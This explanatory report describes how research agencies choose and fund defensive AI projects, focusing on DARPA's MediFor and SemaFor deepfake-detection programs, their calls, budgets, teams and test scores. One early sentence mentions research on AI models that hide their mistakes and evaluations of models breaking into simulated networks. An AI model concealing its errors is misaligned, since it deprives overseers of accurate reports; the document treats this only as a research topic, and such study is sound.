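# How state research agencies choose and structure defensive AI projects

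## How a state agency turns a threat into a funded project

A defensive AI project is publicly funded work that aims to detect, withstand or limit the misuse or failure of AI systems. Much of this work concerns synthetic media, meaning images, audio, video or text that AI has generated or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that imitates a real person or event, such as a video of a head of government announcing a surrender that never happened. Funders include the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA); France's national research agency (ANR); SPRIND, a German federal agency for breakthrough inventions; the European Commission; and the UK AI Security Institute.

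The projects these agencies fund vary a good deal. A detector is software that scores how likely a video is to be fake. An evaluation is a test of an AI model. Researchers might give a language model a simulated company network and record how far it gets in breaking in without help. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and one project might develop a training method that makes a model less likely to hide its mistakes. A police laboratory could install the detector but could not use the training method, whose likely users are the companies that build the models.

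### From a stated need to a handover

The process starts when someone describes a gap. DARPA's *MediFor*, a summary of the agency's first media forensics program, describes how editing software let even unskilled people manipulate images convincingly, while the forensic tools of the time were fragile, did not scale and covered only parts of the problem. DARPA wanted one platform that would find manipulations automatically, describe how they were made and judge the integrity of the whole image or video. This goal is the start of a requirement, a written statement of what a funded tool must do, for whom and how well. The summary covers what the tool must do, but the intended users and performance targets have to be set later, if at all.

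Next an official or a committee writes a call, a public invitation to propose projects for funding under stated rules. DARPA (2023) describes the procedure for its version, the broad agency announcement, in a guide for staff who run such calls. The program manager, who is in charge of the program, drafts the call from a template with room for technical goals, metrics and thresholds. Three criteria for judging proposals are compulsory: scientific and technical merit, contribution to DARPA's mission, and a realistic cost. Staff may use this kind of call only for research in which they can expect applicants to take different approaches. It can therefore fund attempts to build a detector, but an agency that wants a specific finished system must use another procedure.

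Applicants can meet the program manager at an event called a Proposers Day before they write anything. DARPA sometimes publishes a draft call beforehand and invites comments on it. Applicants then have at least 45 days to submit. Many calls also invite a short abstract first. The manager replies within 30 days, either encouraging or discouraging a full proposal, but a discouraged team can usually still apply.

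If DARPA expects any award above $2 million, at least three government employees review each proposal, generally within two weeks. Outside experts may advise on the parts they know. The reviewers mark each proposal "selectable" or "not selectable" without comparing it to the others. The program manager then compares the proposals, weighs risk against the money available, and recommends awards. The manager can overrule a reviewer by explaining why in writing. The director of the technical office then approves the recommendations or substitutes a different choice.

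DARPA calls the winning teams "performers" once they are under contract to do the research. Agencies commonly pay teams in phases, test the results at the end of each phase, and drop some teams as they go. The last step is transition, when an organization takes over a result to use and maintain it, though the procedure doesn't oblige any organization to do so. DARPA tells managers to think about transition while they are still drafting the call, and to ask who the possible partners are and whether anyone has discussed upkeep.

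### Four ways of choosing

DARPA's way rests on one person's judgment. The agency has no laboratories of its own, hires its technical staff for limited terms and gives them wide autonomy, as DARPA's *I2O Office Wide Proposers Day* (2024), a set of slides for potential applicants, explains. The main discipline on a manager with an idea for a program is a list of eight questions, the Heilmeier Catechism, after George Heilmeier, who ran the agency from 1975 to 1977. In DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* they amount to this:

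1. What is the goal, in words free of jargon?
2. How do people do this now, and where do current methods fall short?
3. What is new in the approach, and why should it work?
4. Who would care, and what difference would success make?
5. What are the risks?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. Which tests, midway and at the end, will show whether it worked?

For a deepfake detector, the most important questions are the fourth, about who the work is for, and the eighth, about how to measure success. Intelligence analysts need a different tool from newsrooms, and the manager must choose a measurement before any team has built anything. But the manager also answers the questions, drafts the call and picks the reviewers, so a program tends to reflect its manager's view of the threat.

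Peer review moves the choice to other scientists and lets researchers propose their own topics. ANR's *Selection processes* describes two stages. Researchers first submit a short pre-proposal, which two members of a scientific panel read before the panel decides whom to invite to submit a full proposal. Two panel members and at least two outside experts then review each full proposal, and applicants may respond if they find errors in the experts' reviews. The panel ranks the best projects and keeps a reserve list in case more money becomes available. Because the panels consist of scientists, they are probably better at judging whether an idea is sound than whether a police force needs it.

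In a staged competition, the agency bases some of its decisions on working prototypes instead of plans. For its contest on deepfake detection and prevention, SPRIND (2024) had an expert jury pick 12 teams from almost 50 applications. According to SPRIND, seven teams were still in the second stage when the jury met for the third time, in late November 2025, and chose the winner. The agency pays for several rival attempts and learns from the losers too, but it will abandon some of the work it funds.

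Finally, a government can hire the researchers itself. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. When their own staff do the testing, managers choose projects by assigning people to them, without a call for proposals, applicants or a jury. This is quick and suits work on models that companies will show only to a government, but it leaves the least public record of how projects were chosen. In practice, agencies mix these methods, and the UK institute also gives grants to outside researchers.

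### Contracts, grants and other instruments

The legal form of the money affects who applies and how much control the agency keeps. A government uses a procurement contract to buy goods or services for its own direct use, and a grant to support work that serves a public purpose, with little involvement once the grant is made. A cooperative agreement serves the same purpose as a grant, but the agency expects to be substantially involved in the work. A prize rewards a team for a result that meets published conditions, regardless of what the team spent. DARPA can also use an "other transaction", which falls outside the standard federal rules for contracts and grants. Both sides can negotiate its terms, and the agency uses it partly to attract companies that would otherwise avoid government work. A single broad agency announcement can lead to several of these types of award.

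### Why much of the research stops short of a product

Agencies describe a technology's maturity with technology readiness levels (TRLs). NASA devised the scale in the late 1970s with seven levels and extended it to nine in the 1990s, according to *Scaling up ideas*, a 2025 analysis for the European Commission by Trucco, van Lopik and Zanobetti. The levels below follow the EU's definitions, illustrated with an imaginary deepfake detector.

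| TRL | Stage | The detector at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | Researchers notice that people in fake videos blink oddly |
| 2 | Technology concept | A team proposes blinking as a sign of forgery |
| 3 | Experimental proof of concept | A first program separates a few fakes from genuine clips |
| 4 | Validation in a laboratory | The program works on the team's own collection of clips |
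| 5 | Validation in a relevant environment | It still works on compressed clips from social media |
| 6 | Demonstration in a relevant environment | A near-complete tool handles realistic casework |
| 7 | Prototype in an operational environment | A police laboratory tries the prototype on live cases |
| 8 | Complete and qualified system | The finished tool passes the laboratory's acceptance tests |
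| 9 | System proven in operation | The laboratory relies on it routinely |

A project that ends at TRL 4 has shown that a method works under conditions the team controls. Nobody has yet fitted it to the user's software, tried it on the user's material, trained the staff or agreed to pay for updates. Many projects end near this level because they start low and one grant raises them only a few levels. Among 2,384 projects in Horizon Europe, the EU's research program, Trucco and colleagues found that 39% moved up two levels and 30% three. A team that starts at TRL 1 or 2 and makes typical progress therefore finishes between 3 and 5. These figures may overstate progress. Fewer than a quarter of the sampled projects had finished, so most of the end levels are forecasts, and 89% of the Commission officials who answered a survey saw a risk that teams overstate or understate their level.

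Some calls for projects limit how mature the technology can be. ASTRID, a French program for research with both civil and military uses, funds projects at technology readiness levels (TRL) 1 to 4 that last 18 to 36 months, according to Université de Poitiers' *Programme ASTRID* (2022), a fact sheet for the university's researchers. A follow-up call, ASTRID Maturation, can take the results to TRL 5 or higher, and 48% of its applicants succeed. At that rate, about half of ASTRID teams would not get the follow-up funding even if they all applied.

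The scale also fits AI awkwardly. Trucco and colleagues note that the parts of one AI system can sit at different levels, and that the scale is designed for steady progress and doesn't allow for steps back. Detectors of forged video often have to move back, because a tool that passed its acceptance tests against last year's face-swapping software may not work outside the laboratory against this year's.

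### How to measure a detector

Most detectors return a score, and the user sets a threshold above which the software raises an alarm. The probability of detection is the share of fakes that it flags. The false alarm rate is the share of genuine items that it wrongly flags. Suppose a tester runs ten clips through a detector that scores from 0 to 1:

- five fakes score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30;
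- five genuine clips score 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags four of the five fakes and one of the five genuine clips, so its probability of detection is 80% and its false alarm rate is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches every fake but doubles the false alarm rate to 40%. Neither figure means much alone, because software that flags everything has a 100% probability of detection. How many false alarms a user can tolerate depends on how rare fakes are in the material, so the targets in DARPA's later Semantic Forensics program need careful reading.

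AUC, the area under the curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine item. The ten clips make 25 pairs of one fake and one genuine clip, and the fake scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUC is 22/25, or 0.88. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. AUC is convenient for comparing teams, but a police laboratory has to work at one threshold and will care about the two rates there.

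All of these figures depend on the test material. A detector can learn the quirks of its training clips, such as one camera's noise or one generator's blurred edges, and score higher than it would on other clips. A blind evaluation uses data the developers have never seen. If the detector above fell to an AUC of 0.6 on clips from an unfamiliar generator, the earlier 0.88 would have reflected the developers' choice of clips as much as any ability to detect fakes.

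### What may sway the choice

Three influences can be traced through the American, French, German, British and EU cases. One is whether the end user, the person or body meant to use the result, helped write the requirement. DARPA's rules do not require this. Everyone who must review a draft call works for DARPA, from the program manager to the lawyers and the contracts director. No analyst or police laboratory has to sign it, though a good manager will ask them anyway.

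Vendors of AI models, detection tools or related services are another influence. They can be performers, testers, funders or the subject of the tests. One type of grant in the ANR's general call for 2026 requires a commercial partner that does research in France. ANR (2025) lets these projects skip the panels' first-stage evaluation, which other collaborative projects have to pass, though a security official can still veto them. In the United States, the DARPA slides from November 2024 include plans to work with the makers of large AI models to gain access to those models. The slides also introduce a new program manager, Byron Cook, who held the post on 20% time jointly with Amazon. DARPA staff may not handle proposals in which they have a financial interest, and those who help select a company for an award above $10 million may not take pay from it for a year afterward.

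Projects must also fit the funding calendar. DARPA closes a program-specific call within six months of issuing it, and its programs have end dates. The military offices that might adopt the results have to plan their budgets three years ahead, according to the same slides, so research teams must arrange a handover before the technology exists. There may be no one to pay for the next step once the research is finished, a gap that innovation officials call the "valley of death". The calendar can also determine what gets funded, if a threat becomes urgent just after a call has closed.

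Evidence about all three is lopsided because agencies rarely publish the proposals they reject. The ANR sends each applicant a report on its own proposal, and in its *Appel à projets générique 2026* it published a 314-page list of the projects it selected. DARPA forbids its staff, when they give feedback to applicants, to reveal how many proposals came in, how many won or who reviewed them. SPRIND's "12 out of almost 50" is more informative, but it does not show what the other teams wanted to build. Readers therefore have to infer what went unfunded from the gaps between the needs that users state, the wording of the calls and the lists of winners. Such a gap may exist because the agency never asked for the work, because nobody offered to do it, or because someone offered and lost.

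## DARPA's Media Forensics program, 2016 to 2020

The US government used to rely on imagery from its own collection systems, which its analysts had good reason to trust. As phones and cheap digital cameras spread, analysts had to judge images that strangers had taken, perhaps altered, and posted online. DARPA gave this change as the reason for its Media Forensics program, or MediFor, and argued that the contest between forgers and analysts "currently favors the manipulator".

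In 2008, American newspapers ran a photograph of a missile test released by Iran on their front pages before anyone established that it was fake, according to Route Fifty's *DARPA wants better detection of doctored images* (2015). Few commercial tools could catch such edits, so analysts relied on their own background and experience, and DARPA called their work "more art than science". This account of the need came from DARPA, and the public notices of the call don't mention any intelligence unit or military command that helped write it.

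### The call and the money

DARPA opened the call for proposals, DARPA-BAA-15-58, on September 29, 2015, and closed it eight weeks later. According to HigherGov's *Media Forensics (MediFor)* (2015), any organization could apply and none had to share the cost.

DARPA amended the call twice while applicants were writing. The first amendment, which SAM Daily's *Media Forensics (MediFor)* (2015) reproduces, updated the dollar threshold above which applicants had to supply certified cost data and a subcontracting plan. The second, on October 20, added wording for one technical area and left applicants five weeks to respond.

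DARPA publishes the program's budget in the documents that support its yearly funding requests. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2017) lists $17.0 million for MediFor in fiscal year 2016. The 2018 edition lists $19.1 million for 2017, $28.9 million for 2018 and a request of $23.0 million for 2019. These amounts total about $88 million over four years, not counting 2020.

The planned role of users also changed between the two editions. DARPA intended the technology for operational commands and the intelligence community. In May 2017 it planned to evaluate the MediFor platform during fiscal year 2018 "with selected government users". By February 2018 it planned to evaluate the platform that year on "realistic research data" and to test it on operational data only in 2019. DARPA was by then cutting the budget as development wound down, so there would be less money to fix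 any problems that the users' own data exposed.

### From pixels to an integrity score

MediFor's researchers looked for forgery at three levels, which GovCIO Media's *DARPA Tackles Deepfakes With AI* lists as digital, physical and semantic integrity. *The 2017 Nimble Challenge Evaluation* (Fiscus, Guan and colleagues, 2017) introduces the program's tests with an invented insurance claim that helps explain these levels. Mr. Smith says that his car ran into a ditch in Clarion, Pennsylvania, on December 12 because an excavating company left its site unprotected, and he has a photograph. In fact, a forger took a picture of the site, pasted in a car, added a shadow and hid a fence by copying the arm of a backhoe over it.

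Digital integrity concerns the traces that cameras and software leave in a file. Every camera sensor has tiny irregularities that leave a faint, stable pattern on its pictures, and the pasted car carries the pattern of a different camera. The car may also have been compressed a different number of times than the ground around it. The edit to the backhoe arm left two nearly identical patches in the image.

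Physical integrity concerns whether the scene could exist. In a sunlit photograph, straight lines drawn from points on a shadow through the points on the object that cast them must all meet at the sun's position in the picture. If the lines from a car's shadow meet somewhere else, someone has added the car or the shadow. In video, researchers can check whether objects move along plausible paths.

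Semantic integrity concerns whether the picture agrees with other sources. Older photographs of the site might show the fence. Weather records offer a check on the date and place, and the check works in steps:

1. A developer collects outdoor photographs whose time and location are certain and looks up what the nearest weather station recorded.
2. The developer trains a neural network to estimate those readings from the pixels, using signs such as the color of the sky, the sharpness of shadows and snow on the ground.
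3. An analyst runs Mr. Smith's photograph through the network, which estimates a dry, sunny day.
4. The analyst looks up the station near Clarion and finds that it recorded snow throughout December 12.

When the network's output doesn't match the claim made about a photograph, either the network is wrong or the photograph comes from another day or place. The weight a mismatch deserves depends on how often the network is wrong. Suppose it finds a mismatch in 10% of honest photographs and 60% of misleading ones, a ratio of six to one. If one claim in ten is misleading, the odds that a photograph is misleading start at 1 to 9. A mismatch raises them to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%, which justifies a phone call but is far from proof.

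A second detector can help. Suppose a compression test raises an alarm nine times as often for misleading photographs as for honest ones. If it raises one for this photograph, the odds that the photograph is misleading become 54 to 9, a probability of 86%. This calculation holds only if the two detectors make mistakes independently, and one round of heavy compression can cause errors in several detectors at once.

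Combining detectors in this way is called fusion. MediFor's fusion algorithms were more elaborate, but they also turned many results into one measure of integrity, which lets an organization filter and rank media in bulk. In GovCIO Media's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media*, Matt Turek, a DARPA program manager, compares the tools to a spam filter. An analyst with thousands of images could start with the most doubtful ones. Deciding what a score should mean for a particular job was harder, and DARPA's plans for fiscal year 2019 still included developing measures relevant to "diverse needs of government users and specific missions".

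### Who did the work

DARPA funded 11 performer teams. In 2017, ten teams from 19 organizations entered 49 systems in the first yearly evaluation. Kitware, a software company, worked with UC Berkeley, Dartmouth and the University at Albany. Mayachitra, a small imaging company, worked with UC Riverside and a Navy laboratory at China Lake. SRI International, a research institute, fielded two teams, and Honeywell, the University of Maryland and the University of Southern California fielded one each. According to Purdue University's *Media Forensics Integrity Analytics*, the Purdue team drew on researchers from seven universities. Its partners included Notre Dame and universities in Italy and Brazil.

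Some of the teams worked at all three levels. *DISCOVER*, a page by GRIP-UNINA, an image-processing group at the University of Naples, describes a project named DiSPARITY that covered both spliced images and genuine pictures reused in a false context.

Companies thus took part mainly as researchers and contractors. None of the 19 organizations made photo-editing software or ran a social media platform, although the forgers relied on both.

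### The yearly tests

DARPA had the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) test the teams' systems every year from 2017 to 2020. NIST called the series the Nimble Challenge at first and the Media Forensics Challenge from 2018. A separate group made the forgeries, so that no team could build a test to suit its own detector. The group recorded each edit with special software, because edits to an image are nearly impossible to reconstruct afterwards.

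The main tasks were these:

- **Detection:** decide whether someone has manipulated an image or video.
- **Localization:** mark the altered pixels or, in a video, the altered stretch of time.
- **Splice detection:** decide whether one image contains a piece of another, and mark the piece in both.
- **Provenance filtering:** search a huge collection for images related to the one under test.
- **Provenance graph building:** draw a family tree of those images, from the originals to the final forgery.

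NIST scored detection by AUC and by the probability of detection at a false alarm rate of 5%. For localization it compared the system's map of altered pixels with the true one, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of altered and unaltered pixels that the system labels correctly. FP is the number of unaltered pixels it marks as altered, and FN is the number of altered pixels it misses. A perfect map scores 1, and a map unrelated to the truth scores 0. To score family trees, NIST doubled the number of images and links that the two trees share and divided the result by the total number in the two trees combined.

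In 2018 the teams received encrypted test files on April 4 and the key to the images a week later. They had until May 2 to submit their results, and NIST scheduled the scores for May 16. Performers also handed over whole systems in software containers for blind evaluation. The test sets grew, as these figures from Fiscus and Guan (2020), in *Media Forensics Challenge Evaluation Overview*, show:

| Year | Test images | Test videos | Provenance queries | Images to search |
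|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 4,000 | 360 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 2018 | 17,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 2019 | 16,000 | 1,500 | 9,400 | 2 million |
| 2020 | 20,000 | 2,500 | 5,900 | 2 million |

In 2017 the best system that scored every image reached an AUC of 0.70. NIST also let teams skip images that their method could not handle, and one system reached 0.85 that way but scored only 8% of the images. Narrow methods did much better on the edits they suited. One system scored 0.58 over all manipulations and 0.86 on images altered only by cropping. This is a good argument for combining methods (fusion).

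The best AUC for images rose to 0.87 in 2019 and fell to 0.80 in 2020. For video, Kitware scored 0.58 in 2017, the best team scored 0.59 in 2018, and the best score in 2020 was 0.92. NIST changed the test data every time and made it more complex, and Guan, Ghorbanian and colleagues warn in *NIST Open Media Forensics Challenge (OpenMFC)* that the scores don't allow a like-for-like comparison. The drop in the image score may therefore reflect harder forgeries rather than worse detectors.

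Localization stayed weak. The highest MCC for images was 0.22 in both 2017 and 2019, and the 2017 system answered for about 7% of them. *2018 Media Forensics Challenges (MFC18)* (Lee, Yates and colleagues, 2020) reports better results for provenance. In 2018 the best system found 90% of the related images within its first 300 results, and the best family trees scored 0.57, up from 0.42 in 2017. The best AUC in 2018 was 0.77 for splice detection and 0.85 for determining whether a picture really came from a claimed event, such as a hurricane or a marathon.

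At a 5% false alarm rate, the leading image result in 2020 detected only 44% of forgeries, and the leading video result detected only 27%, despite an AUC of 0.92. If an analyst received 10,000 images, 100 of them forged, software with the image result's rates would flag 44 forgeries and 495 genuine images, so about one alarm in twelve would be correct. This could still save work, since the analyst would examine 539 images instead of 10,000, but the software would miss 56 forgeries.

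### Deepfakes arrive, and what the call left out

Deepfakes appeared in late 2017, about two years after the call closed. Many early ones were made with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network produces fakes and another learns to detect them, so that each improves the other. In May 2017 DARPA mentioned "evolving media-editing technologies" in its plans for fiscal year 2018. In February 2018 it named synthetic media made with generative adversarial techniques in its plans for the same year. The year's budget was $28.879 million in both documents, so DARPA added the new threat without adding money.

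NIST moved just as fast and included a GAN test in its spring 2018 evaluation, which Lee and colleagues believe was the first of its kind. NIST could probably do this because the call covered manipulation in general and the yearly evaluations gave it a regular occasion to add a task. But the test was small, with 1,340 images and 118 videos. Many of the fakes also contained ordinary edits such as color changes, so a detector could succeed without recognizing GAN output. The best image AUC was 0.79, and Lee and colleagues advise caution with the results.

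Other gaps came from the wording of the call, which asked for research on "visual media" and so excluded faked voices and machine-written text. The call also didn't cover intent. NIST's detection task counted any manipulation as a hit, whether someone had removed a lamppost from a holiday picture or a soldier from a battlefield, even though DARPA had acknowledged that many manipulations are harmless. An analyst looking for propaganda would need to separate harmless manipulations from harmful ones. In 2019 DARPA announced a successor program that moved toward semantic methods and covered attribution and characterization as well as detection.

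### OpenMFC, the unpaid successor

As MediFor ended in 2020, NIST opened its tests to everyone as the Open Media Forensics Challenge, or OpenMFC. The container system had kept most outsiders away because it required finished, well-packaged software. Under the new rules, participants ran their own detectors and submitted only the results, which removed worries about intellectual property because they didn't have to share their code. NIST neither charged nor paid participants.

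The first round of the Open Media Forensics Challenge drew 59 registrations. On the 2019 image detection test, a team formerly funded by DARPA scored 0.81 and the best outsider 0.62, according to Guan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Open Media Forensics Challenge (OpenMFC) 2020-2021*. On the 2018 GAN images, outsiders scored 0.69 and the DARPA teams 0.79. The outsiders told NIST that they could spare only limited time without funding, that the training data were complex and that editing tools changed too quickly. The gap may not be due to funding alone, since the DARPA teams also had years of experience with these tests.

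Guan and colleagues report that the same former performer later trained its detector on the answers to the 2019 test, which NIST had by then released, and that its AUC on that test rose from 0.81 to 0.99. The final leaderboard still lists Mayachitra first with a score of 0.99, which anyone who doesn't know about the training data could mistake for evidence that the problem is solved.

Outside interest was broad, but few teams posted results. By 2021 NIST had sent its datasets to more than 500 people in 26 countries and regions, yet only six team names appear on the final leaderboards of its *Open Media Forensics Challenge*. The leaderboards for general video manipulation and for a simple splice test, which NIST had added for beginners, are empty.

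The last entries date from June 2024, when a team from CERTH, a Greek research center, reached an AUC of 0.82 on deepfake videos. NIST still listed the small collection of clips from 2018 as the test set for that task, although forgers had newer generators by then. In January 2025, NIST staff said updated deepfake sets were still on the way. The challenge's website now carries a notice that the evaluation has finished.

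## DARPA's Semantic Forensics program, 2020 to 2024

On August 23, 2019, DARPA opened the call for Semantic Forensics, or SemaFor, the successor to MediFor, which still had a year to run. Applicants had until November 21 to submit full proposals. SemaFor added audio and text to the images and video that MediFor covered, and DARPA wanted software that could examine all four together.

In slides for applicants titled *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)*, Turek (2019) listed what software had recently become able to fake, including rental listings, dating profiles and résumés. The slides also described the attacks that DARPA expected next. Forgers might invent news events in bulk, plant false evidence against an official, or demand money to withhold a compromising fake, called a "ransomfake".

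### From fingerprints to meaning

Most detectors in 2019 relied on statistical traces. Image detectors looked for the kinds of sensor noise and compression marks that MediFor's researchers had studied. Text detectors looked for unusually predictable passages, because language models choose more predictable words than people do. Such methods can work well on familiar fakes, but a forger who knows about them can adapt, for example by copying a real camera's noise pattern onto a fake photograph.

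DARPA would not accept proposals that used sensor noise patterns and fingerprint technologies, according to ExecutiveBiz's *DARPA Posts Presolicitation Notice for Semantic Media Detection Concepts* (2019). In DARPA's *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor) Frequently Asked Questions* (2019), officials told applicants that skilled adversaries could mask such fingerprints fairly easily.

DARPA wanted researchers to look for errors of meaning. It defined semantic information as elements such as words, signs, sounds and visible objects, the relationships between them, and their relationship to the real world. DARPA's *SemaFor*, the program's public summary, gives the example of a GAN-generated face with mismatched earrings. Each earring may look perfect, with no flawed pixels, but most people wear matching earrings.

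In the call, which Route Fifty's *DARPA's disinformation detector* (2019) quotes, DARPA argued that such errors favor the defender. A forger has to get every semantic detail right, while a defender needs to find only one mistake, or a few. If a story contains *n* details that software can check, and the forger's software gets each one wrong with probability *p*, the chance of at least one mistake is:

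1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fake story contains 20 details and the software gets each one wrong 10% of the time, 88% of fake stories will contain at least one mistake. This assumes that the errors are independent, which probably overstates the defender's advantage, since software that gets one detail right is likely to get similar ones right too.

The advantage shrinks quickly as generators improve. At an error rate of 2%, only 33% of the fake stories contain a mistake. Genuine stories also contain mismatches, because reporters misremember the weather, some people wear earrings that don't match, and software misreads photographs. If the checking software wrongly finds a mismatch in 1% of genuine details, it will flag about 18% of genuine stories. So a defender can act on a single inconsistency only if the checks almost never fail. Turek anticipated part of this problem and told applicants that strong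 proposals would explain how their software could detect its own misreadings.

### The protest story

Turek's slides use an invented news story to show what the program's three kinds of algorithm should do. The story is dated April 1, 2019, and carries the name of a news organization, NewsWire, and the byline Bob Smith. According to the text, "a vast, violent group" gathered in front of the US Capitol on a rainy spring day to protest cuts to Social Security. An image, a video and an audio clip accompany the text. In the audio clip, a speaker welcomes everyone on "this beautiful spring day", and the crowd cheers.

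**Detection** means reasoning about semantic inconsistencies to determine whether someone has falsified the media. For this story it could work as follows:

1. The software extracts the people, places, events and moods from the text, the image, the video and the audio.
2. It matches the extracted elements with one another. The text mentions a protest and the other media fit one, so on this point the story is consistent.
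3. It checks the claim that the group was violent. A friendly welcome and cheering don't fit that claim, so the software records an inconsistency.
4. It produces a score and the evidence for it, which an analyst can check.

**Attribution** means checking whether media came from the source it names. For example, a story might be credited to Bob Smith of NewsWire, but Smith is a technology reporter who doesn't cover social events, the vocabulary suggests a different author, and NewsWire uses a different style of image. The software would conclude that the byline is wrong, but it would not identify the real author. This limit matters because the US government's legal authority to respond may depend on who is behind a fake, as *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024) explains. The evaluators later broadened the term, and by 2025 it included identifying the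 AI model or person that produced the manipulation.

**Characterization** means determining whether someone falsified the media with malicious intent, which DARPA defined as aiming to create a negative reaction in the real world. Turek classes the protest story as malicious because it contains many inconsistencies, nothing supports the word "violent", and the claim that it came from a credible organization fails.

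Characterization addresses a gap in MediFor, whose detection test treated harmless retouching and propaganda alike. In DARPA's *Uncovering the Who, Why, and How Behind Manipulated Media* (2019), Turek notes that the film industry has used computer-generated imagery for years. But the evidence for intent is indirect, because an editor who mistakenly attached the wrong audio file to a genuine article would also produce a mismatch.

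### Four technical areas

DARPA divided the work into four technical areas. Applicants could bid for any of them, with a separate proposal for each.

| Area | Main task | Awards planned | What it supplied to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection, attribution and characterization | Write the algorithms | Several | A score and evidence for each item |
| 2. Explanation and integration | Combine the algorithms in one prototype | One | A common software interface and computers for the tests |
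| 3. Evaluation | Define the measurements and run the tests | One | Sample data and scoring software |
| 4. Challenge curation | Collect the newest fakes and anticipate threats | Several | Threat models and difficult test cases |

The areas depended heavily on each other. Algorithm teams had to package their software for the integrator, who had to have a stable prototype ready before each evaluation. The evaluator needed the challenge teams' fakes to keep the tests up to date and the integrator's computers to run them. A delay by the integrator could delay every algorithm team's test.

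The integrator also had to combine the algorithm teams' results into a single score for detection, attribution and characterization. That only works if every team calibrates its scores, so that four out of five items its software scores at 0.8 are fake. Otherwise the team with the most overconfident software would have the most influence on the combined score. MediFor's integrity score had raised the same difficulty with fewer kinds of media.

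The program had two phases of 18 months and a third of 12. Turek planned evaluations every eight months, or about six over the four years. Between evaluations, the algorithm teams had to attend week-long hackathons and try their software on the challenge teams' fakes. The test material would also become harder, moving from single news articles to social media posts, then to technical propaganda such as a state's claims about a new missile, and finally to collections of articles about one event.

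DARPA also set rules against conflicts of interest. No institution could win awards for both algorithms and integration, and the evaluator could not work on either. A challenge team could work on the algorithms, but only with a plan for managing the conflict, since it would know which fakes might appear in the tests. However, DARPA told applicants that a company leading an algorithm team could still work for the integrator as a subcontractor.

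### The teams, and what the companies did

DARPA received 37 proposals, according to the Pentagon's contract announcement, which HigherGov's *HR001120C0126* reproduces. The first known contract began in June 2020. DARPA (2021) announced the teams the following March and named the organizations that led them:

- **Algorithms:** Kitware, Purdue University, SRI International and the University of California, Berkeley.
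- **Integration:** Lockheed Martin's Advanced Technology Laboratories.
- **Evaluation:** PAR Government Systems.
- **Challenge curation:** Accenture Federal Services, Google with Carahsoft, New York University, NVIDIA, and Systems & Technology Research. (Carahsoft resells technology to government agencies.)

All four organizations leading the algorithm teams had worked on MediFor, Berkeley as a partner of Kitware. This gave DARPA experienced teams from the start, and it put researchers who had built many of the earlier statistical detectors in charge of moving away from them.

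In SemaFor, unlike in MediFor, DARPA brought in companies that run large platforms or make generators, and asked them to describe the threat. Google was to advise on disinformation threats to large internet platforms. NVIDIA, which makes the chips that run much AI software and also develops image generators, was to provide generation algorithms and explain what its next hardware might make possible. New York University offered a connection to media companies through the NYC Media Lab.

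Accenture, which had the task closest to a real user, was to assess whether the tools would be practical for the Global Engagement Center, the part of the State Department that led work against foreign disinformation.

Companies such as NVIDIA and Google know which threats are coming before academic researchers do, which is a good reason to involve them. But they also have a commercial interest in which threats the government takes seriously. DARPA limited the risk of bias by having another organization run the evaluation and by using five challenge teams instead of one.

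The contracts differed in size. Systems & Technology Research won a $4.8 million contract in August 2020, according to SAM Daily's *HR001120C0129 Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)* (2024). Defense Daily's *Contract Award Lockheed Martin Advanced Technology Laboratories* reports that the contract for Lockheed Martin, the integrator, reached $37.2 million after the Air Force Research Laboratory, which handles it for DARPA, added $19.3 million. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to finish prototype system to detect and defeat disinformation* (2024) dates that addition to August 2024 and gives October 2026 as the expected finish. More than half of the money for the prototype was therefore added in 2024, the year the original four-year plan would have ended.

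PAR led the program's evaluation in 2021, but it is harder to establish who ran it in later years. Aptima (2025), a Massachusetts company that studies human performance, called itself the program's test and evaluation lead in a May 2025 press release. Cassani and Bautista present results from the program in *Synthetic Media in the Information Battlespace*, and their biographies list Laura Cassani of Aptima as the principal investigator for evaluation. Neither the press release nor the biography gives a start date.

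PAR's contract began on June 17, 2020, and DARPA later extended it from June 2024 to the end of December 2024. Its value fell by only 6%, from $11.9 million to $11.2 million, so PAR received nearly all the money planned for it. Aptima is therefore unlikely to have replaced PAR early. It may have worked alongside PAR for some time or taken over near the end.

### What the targets meant for different users

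DARPA raised the targets with each phase. It set the same targets for detection and attribution, and a separate one for ranking items by how malicious they were. The lower half of the table shows what the detection targets would mean for a million items, 1% of them fake, and for 1,000 disputed items, half of them fake.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of detection | 80% | 85% | 90% |
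| False alarm rate | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| Accuracy in ranking by malice | 70% | 80% | 85% |
| **One million items, 1% fake** | | | |
| Fakes found, out of 10,000 | 8,000 | 8,500 | 9,000 |
| False alarms | 99,000 | 79,200 | 49,500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 7% | 10% | 15% |
| **1,000 disputed items, half fake** | | | |
| Fakes found, out of 500 | 400 | 425 | 450 |
| False alarms | 50 | 40 | 25 |
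| Share of flags that are right | 89% | 91% | 95% |

The final target was ambitious. At the same false alarm rate of 5%, MediFor's leading image result in 2020 had caught 44% of forgeries, although on a different test. Turek's slides list a rate of 60% for people trying to spot deepfakes, and an image detector that already met the phase 1 target by catching 80% of fakes with 10% false alarms. So phase 1 required no better scores than the best image software already achieved, but on stories that mixed several media.

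The million items represent the stream of news and posts that an intelligence analyst or a social media platform might monitor. Even at the final target, the software flags 58,500 items, and about 85% of them are genuine. It can still put the most doubtful items at the top of an analyst's queue and leave out the other 941,500. But a platform that deleted every flagged item would delete 49,500 genuine ones. For half of the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

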